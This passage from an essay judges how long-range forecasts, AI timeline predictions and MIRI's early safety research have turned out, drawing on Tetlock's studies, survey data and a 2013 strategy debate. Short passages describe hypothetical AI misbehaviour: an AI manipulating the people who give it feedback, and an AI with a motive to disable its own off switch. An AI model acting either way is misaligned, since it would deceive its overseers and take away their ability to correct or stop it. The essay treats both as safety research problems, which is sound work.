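The Arb results are evidence against the view that nobody can foresee anything about technology 30 years ahead. They are much weaker evidence about P, because the writers were not choosing actions. Asimov also predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He was right, but nobody in 1964 could have worked out from this how to make the telephones of 2014 better for society.

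### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock asked some of his experts for forecasts that could not be checked until long after his book appeared. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), first circulated in 2023. They thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding and support", without which they might never have written the paper.

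The study meets the requirements that most of Muehlhauser's material failed. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields. They also used two baselines, one that always predicts no change and another that gives every case a probability equal to the rate at which such events actually occurred. The second is demanding because no forecaster could have known that rate in advance.

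The Brier scores were:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
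| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was about half that of the better baseline. On average, they had given a 72% probability to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. Across all three periods, 23% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% were false alarms, compared with 45% of the other forecasters'. Expertise did not help with forecasts about borders, where errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time.

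This is the best evidence so far that some people can foresee some political events 25 years ahead, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, and only 15 nuclear specialists took part. They judged about one country a minute, on a scale that forced them to round small risks to 0 or 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a "sporting chance", so the results don't show that long-range foresight is common.

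They also show how a rare disaster could turn a good forecasting record into a bad one. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score on nuclear war would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. So specialists' success with familiar kinds of change is weak evidence about how well they would foresee an unprecedented event, such as the arrival of AGI.

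For P, the most interesting part of the study is one forecaster's explanation from 1997. The forecaster expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea first tested a bomb nine years later. But the forecaster thought international sanctions were "no match for nationalist passions" there, so the forecast identified the danger without offering a remedy. On the Middle East, the forecaster expected Israel and the United States to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. If their efforts are part of the reason that Iran, Iraq and Libya had no bomb by 2022, targeted action can sometimes work over decades, but the study did not test whether they made a difference. It does suggest that planners can use forecasts to decide where to act, even if they must find out by other means what to do.

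### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest studies of human forecasters cover much shorter periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven forecasting records, to consider threats to humanity. The organizers wanted to know whether people's short-term accuracy is linked to their long-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for later in the century, and three years is too short to test those forecasts directly.

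Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested periods of 10 and 25 years, using simple statistical models instead of human judgment. They found the models reasonably well calibrated, meaning outcomes fell within the stated ranges about as often as they should. For economic quantities that drift without returning to a fixed average, the model that worked was a random walk. In its simplest form, it uses today's value as the best guess for any future date and widens the range of uncertainty with the square root of time. A typical error of 2 points after one year becomes 10 points after 25 years.

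A planner can learn from such a forecast how large a change to prepare for, but not its direction or what would influence it.

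## How AI forecasts and early AI safety work have turned out

Muehlhauser and Sinick most wanted to plan for AGI, and thirteen years have passed since they discussed it. A planner in 2013 had to estimate when AGI would arrive, guess what kind of machine it would be, and choose work that would still be useful by then.

### Muehlhauser's wide range

A month before he wrote to Sinick, Muehlhauser argued in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) that nobody should be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 guide for readers of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists two reasons for this view besides his doubts about surveys, hardware trends and software. Research on expertise suggested that experts would predict this badly, and a collapse of society or a change in the incentives to develop AI could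 move the date a long way.

The two limits fall in 2043 and 2113. Hardly any outcome could prove such a range wrong, because doubting that AI will arrive by 2043 does not rule out its arrival in 2028. The question Muehlhauser then gave Sinick assumed a wait of 40 to 90 years, and that assumption has held up less well. The surveys Muehlhauser distrusted gave earlier dates. In the set of surveys that Bostrom reported, AI researchers' median dates for human-level AI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

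### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Muehlhauser's low opinion of experts' predicted dates for AI matched an earlier study. MIRI had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect public predictions of human-level AI (AI Impacts, 2015). Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) analyzed 95 of them and reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

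Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. The public dataset does not divide people into experts and non-experts. Her correction means that this study gives no reason to think AI researchers predict AI as poorly as everyone else, but it does not show that they can predict it.

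AI Impacts, the forecasting group founded in 2014 where Grace worked, reanalyzed the data. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date by which people thought AI was more likely than not to arrive is 2037. People who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long as later predictors did, which suggests that decades of progress had little effect on predictions. Researchers working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

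AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* attributes much of this optimism to a selection effect, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and estimates the resulting bias at decades. Correcting the 2037 median by that much would have moved it to the 2050s or later. As of late 2026, that correction appears to have been in the wrong direction, though nobody will know until AGI arrives. The reading group's guide had mentioned that people close to the work might instead be optimistic because they understood it better.

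Muehlhauser reviewed the oldest forecasts in 2016, in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* He found that optimism about reaching human-level AI within 20 years peaked between 1956 and 1973, that later writers commonly exaggerate even this episode, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The early failures are therefore a weaker reason to dismiss later forecasts than they would be if AI researchers had always promised human-level machines within 20 years, as sceptics often say. A 1972 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie supports him, because its answers about when human-level AI would arrive were spread fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

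### Forecasters who expected too little

Forecasts of particular AI achievements are easier to grade. Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016 about when machines would reach a series of milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared their answers with what happened. The researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% ranges, which is about how often a well-calibrated group should miss. In that case, AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

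Forecasters did worse once language models began to improve quickly. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress and gave very low probability to scores as high as the actual ones. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

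In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast alone, discussed the questions within their own group, and then debated them in mixed groups before forecasting again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3%, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's later assessment. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025.

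The superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84, both far worse than a guess of 50% would have scored. The experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but a planner who trusted either group would have prepared for a different outcome. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a probability of 8.6%, the experts' figure, should happen about one time in twelve. Steinhardt's results make bad luck a less likely explanation, because the errors ran in the same direction on several tests.

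Some people already think the tournament's long-range forecasts are too late. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives 2060 as the superforecasters' date for advanced AI, with a range starting in 2035, and 2046 as the experts' date, with a range starting in 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company.

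These forecasters follow AI for a living, so the selection effect may apply to them too. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. It also cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years. Erdil's forecast is now an example of a long timeline, but it would have been close to a short one by that earlier standard.

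If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are roughly right, safety researchers who started in 2013 had about 15 years, not 40 to 90. P is a claim about distant events, so the shorter the wait turns out to be, the less P applied to MIRI's situation, though nobody in 2013 could have relied on the wait being short.

### Aaronson changes his priorities

Aaronson had conceded that his priorities would change if AI were expected sooner, and in 2022 he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety at OpenAI. There he designed a watermark for chatbot text, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets someone with the key recognize the text as machine-written.

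In a lecture that November, Aaronson said he had waited because researchers need either experiments or a mathematical theory they agree on, and he thought AI safety had long had neither. Language models had now given them something to experiment on. He had answered his old question of how to act by waiting for machines he could study. The problem he then chose was people misusing existing chatbots, not the AGI debated in 2013.

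### Start early or wait for better tools

MIRI had already heard the case for waiting from others. On 27 October 2013, a few weeks after Sinick's findings appeared, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with three critics, Karnofsky (then at GiveWell), Steinhardt (then a graduate student at Stanford) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist at Stanford and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic). MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript.

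Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard to attack with pure theory. In MIRI's transcript, he argues that more advanced AI would itself be a tool for solving it, perhaps making it easier by orders of magnitude, and that the right laboratory was one where researchers could "poke" an AI. He also thought the problem was too big for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large, varied academic field, comparable to string theory. On this view, researchers in 2013 had worse tools and fewer colleagues than later researchers would have.

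Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop so quickly that nobody would have time to use the tools once they were good. He also doubted that people could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with this problem. He estimated that specifying the AI's goals was about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the system rigorously enough that it would keep those goals while rewriting its own code. If so, developers could not add safety to a finished system, and somebody had to start work on it early.

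The same estimate made publication risky, because if most Friendly AI research is about how to build AI well, other people can use it to build AI badly. Muehlhauser had described this danger of backfiring. Yudkowsky said he could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a friendly AI but nobody had worked out how to build an AGI five years earlier. He was counting on a project that had cared about safety from the beginning, and had never had much hope of handing results to a careless one 30 years later.

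As a compromise, Steinhardt suggested that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can apply it, so early research could help even a project that had not planned for it.

Both sides have turned out to be partly right. AI is becoming the research tool Karnofsky wanted, if the AI Futures Project's estimate is correct. But it is also speeding up AI development. If it triples the pace of safety research and everything else, safety researchers are no more likely to meet the deadline than before. Waiting was the better choice only if AI helps more with safety than with building stronger AI, or if developers slow down to let safety catch up.

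### Guessing the machine

In a study of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016, Muehlhauser observed that it is probably easier to forecast *what* machines will be able to do than *how* they will do it. Friendly AI research depended on forecasting how machines would do it.

The October conversation shows how hard it was. Yudkowsky said neural networks were still around but had lost. Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks, whose admirers had enjoyed not understanding them, from newer ones with better theory behind them. He thought researchers now preferred systems with transparent internals. But the leading AI systems of the following decade were very large neural networks whose workings nobody fully understood.

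But he was right about the reason. He said that AI researchers first look for an algorithm that performs well, only then try to interpret it, and use it anyway if it proves hard to interpret. He added that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier.

The critics better anticipated which kind of AI might come first. Amodei and Steinhardt found it plausible that people would build a system that simply answered questions in English. Yudkowsky thought that building such a system without giving it goals would take 50 years longer than building Friendly AI. Chatbots arrived within ten years, but they do not settle the argument, because he meant very powerful systems and because companies soon began turning chatbots into agents that pursue goals.

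Amodei also suggested that an AI might learn human values from a feedback process in which it explained its output to people and they judged whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky feared that a capable AI would manipulate the people giving the feedback. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train neural networks on people's comparisons of their behavior, and AI companies later used the method in chatbots. It made those chatbots far more useful but didn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection, which concerns machines that are better at persuasion than their judges are at detecting it.

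One of MIRI's research problems depended little on the machine's design. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but has no motive to disable its own off switch. An AI told to stack red blocks as high as possible has such a motive, because it can't stack blocks once someone shuts it down. Steinhardt agreed that the problem mattered but thought other problems had to come first. The problem is now relevant to anyone who gives an AI agent a long task.

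### MIRI changes course

By 2020 MIRI had concluded that its technical program was not working. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), it concentrated from 2013 on the mathematics of idealized reasoners, which it later called Agent Foundations, and on giving the young field outside MIRI a good start. In 2017 it turned to new research that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

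After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research in 2023. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to do so later. Its leaders thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan they knew of.

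This result matches what P predicts, but it gives little evidence that distance caused the failure. A small group aimed mathematical research at one distant event for years and judged that it had failed. MIRI blamed the difficulty of the problem and the shortage of time, not how far off the event was. The push that Soares called a failure began in 2017, when MIRI knew much more about the machines than it had in 2013. Since that push failed even with the added knowledge, the earlier work could have failed for reasons other than distance.

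The argument from P recommends moving from targeted to broad interventions, but MIRI did not do that either. A treaty to halt one technology is a highly targeted policy. MIRI was still trying to change the same event, but now through governments, and it believed the event was less than a decade away.

Some people thought MIRI had given up on research too early. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, wrote in a dissenting footnote that she believed research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies most lacked solid technical arguments. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If that is right, MIRI's failure shows that a few related ideas did not work, and most possible approaches remain untested.

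### The field that grew up around it

A defender of the early work can argue that it built a field and trained people even where the mathematics did not achieve its aim. MIRI intended some of this. Muehlhauser told the October meeting that technical problems attracted very able people and drew more attention from academics than strategy papers did. Yudkowsky was even more candid about the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in proving that an AI can trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. He doubted that it was a serious barrier to AI and valued it mainly because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

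Christiano is the best example in the transcript. In 2013 he was developing a theory of probability and mathematical truth that had come out of a MIRI workshop. Four years later he was working on a very different subject, training neural networks on human feedback. His career fits the hope that a targeted effort can have broad effects, but there is no way to tell from it what he would have done without MIRI.

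The growth of the field is hard to credit to MIRI for the same reason. In 2013, Amodei suggested that there might be a "watershed" when people saw that AI was close and began to take its dangers seriously, but Yudkowsky did not want to count on it. Something like it happened in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI connects the change in opinion with the release of ChatGPT. People might have begun to take the risk seriously without any early research, but fewer people would already have spent years on the problem.

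Not all of MIRI's influence promoted safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman runs one of these companies and may have been exaggerating to tease a critic. If he was even partly right, the harm came from spreading the idea of AGI rather than from any theorem, because developers could pursue AGI and ignore the warnings.
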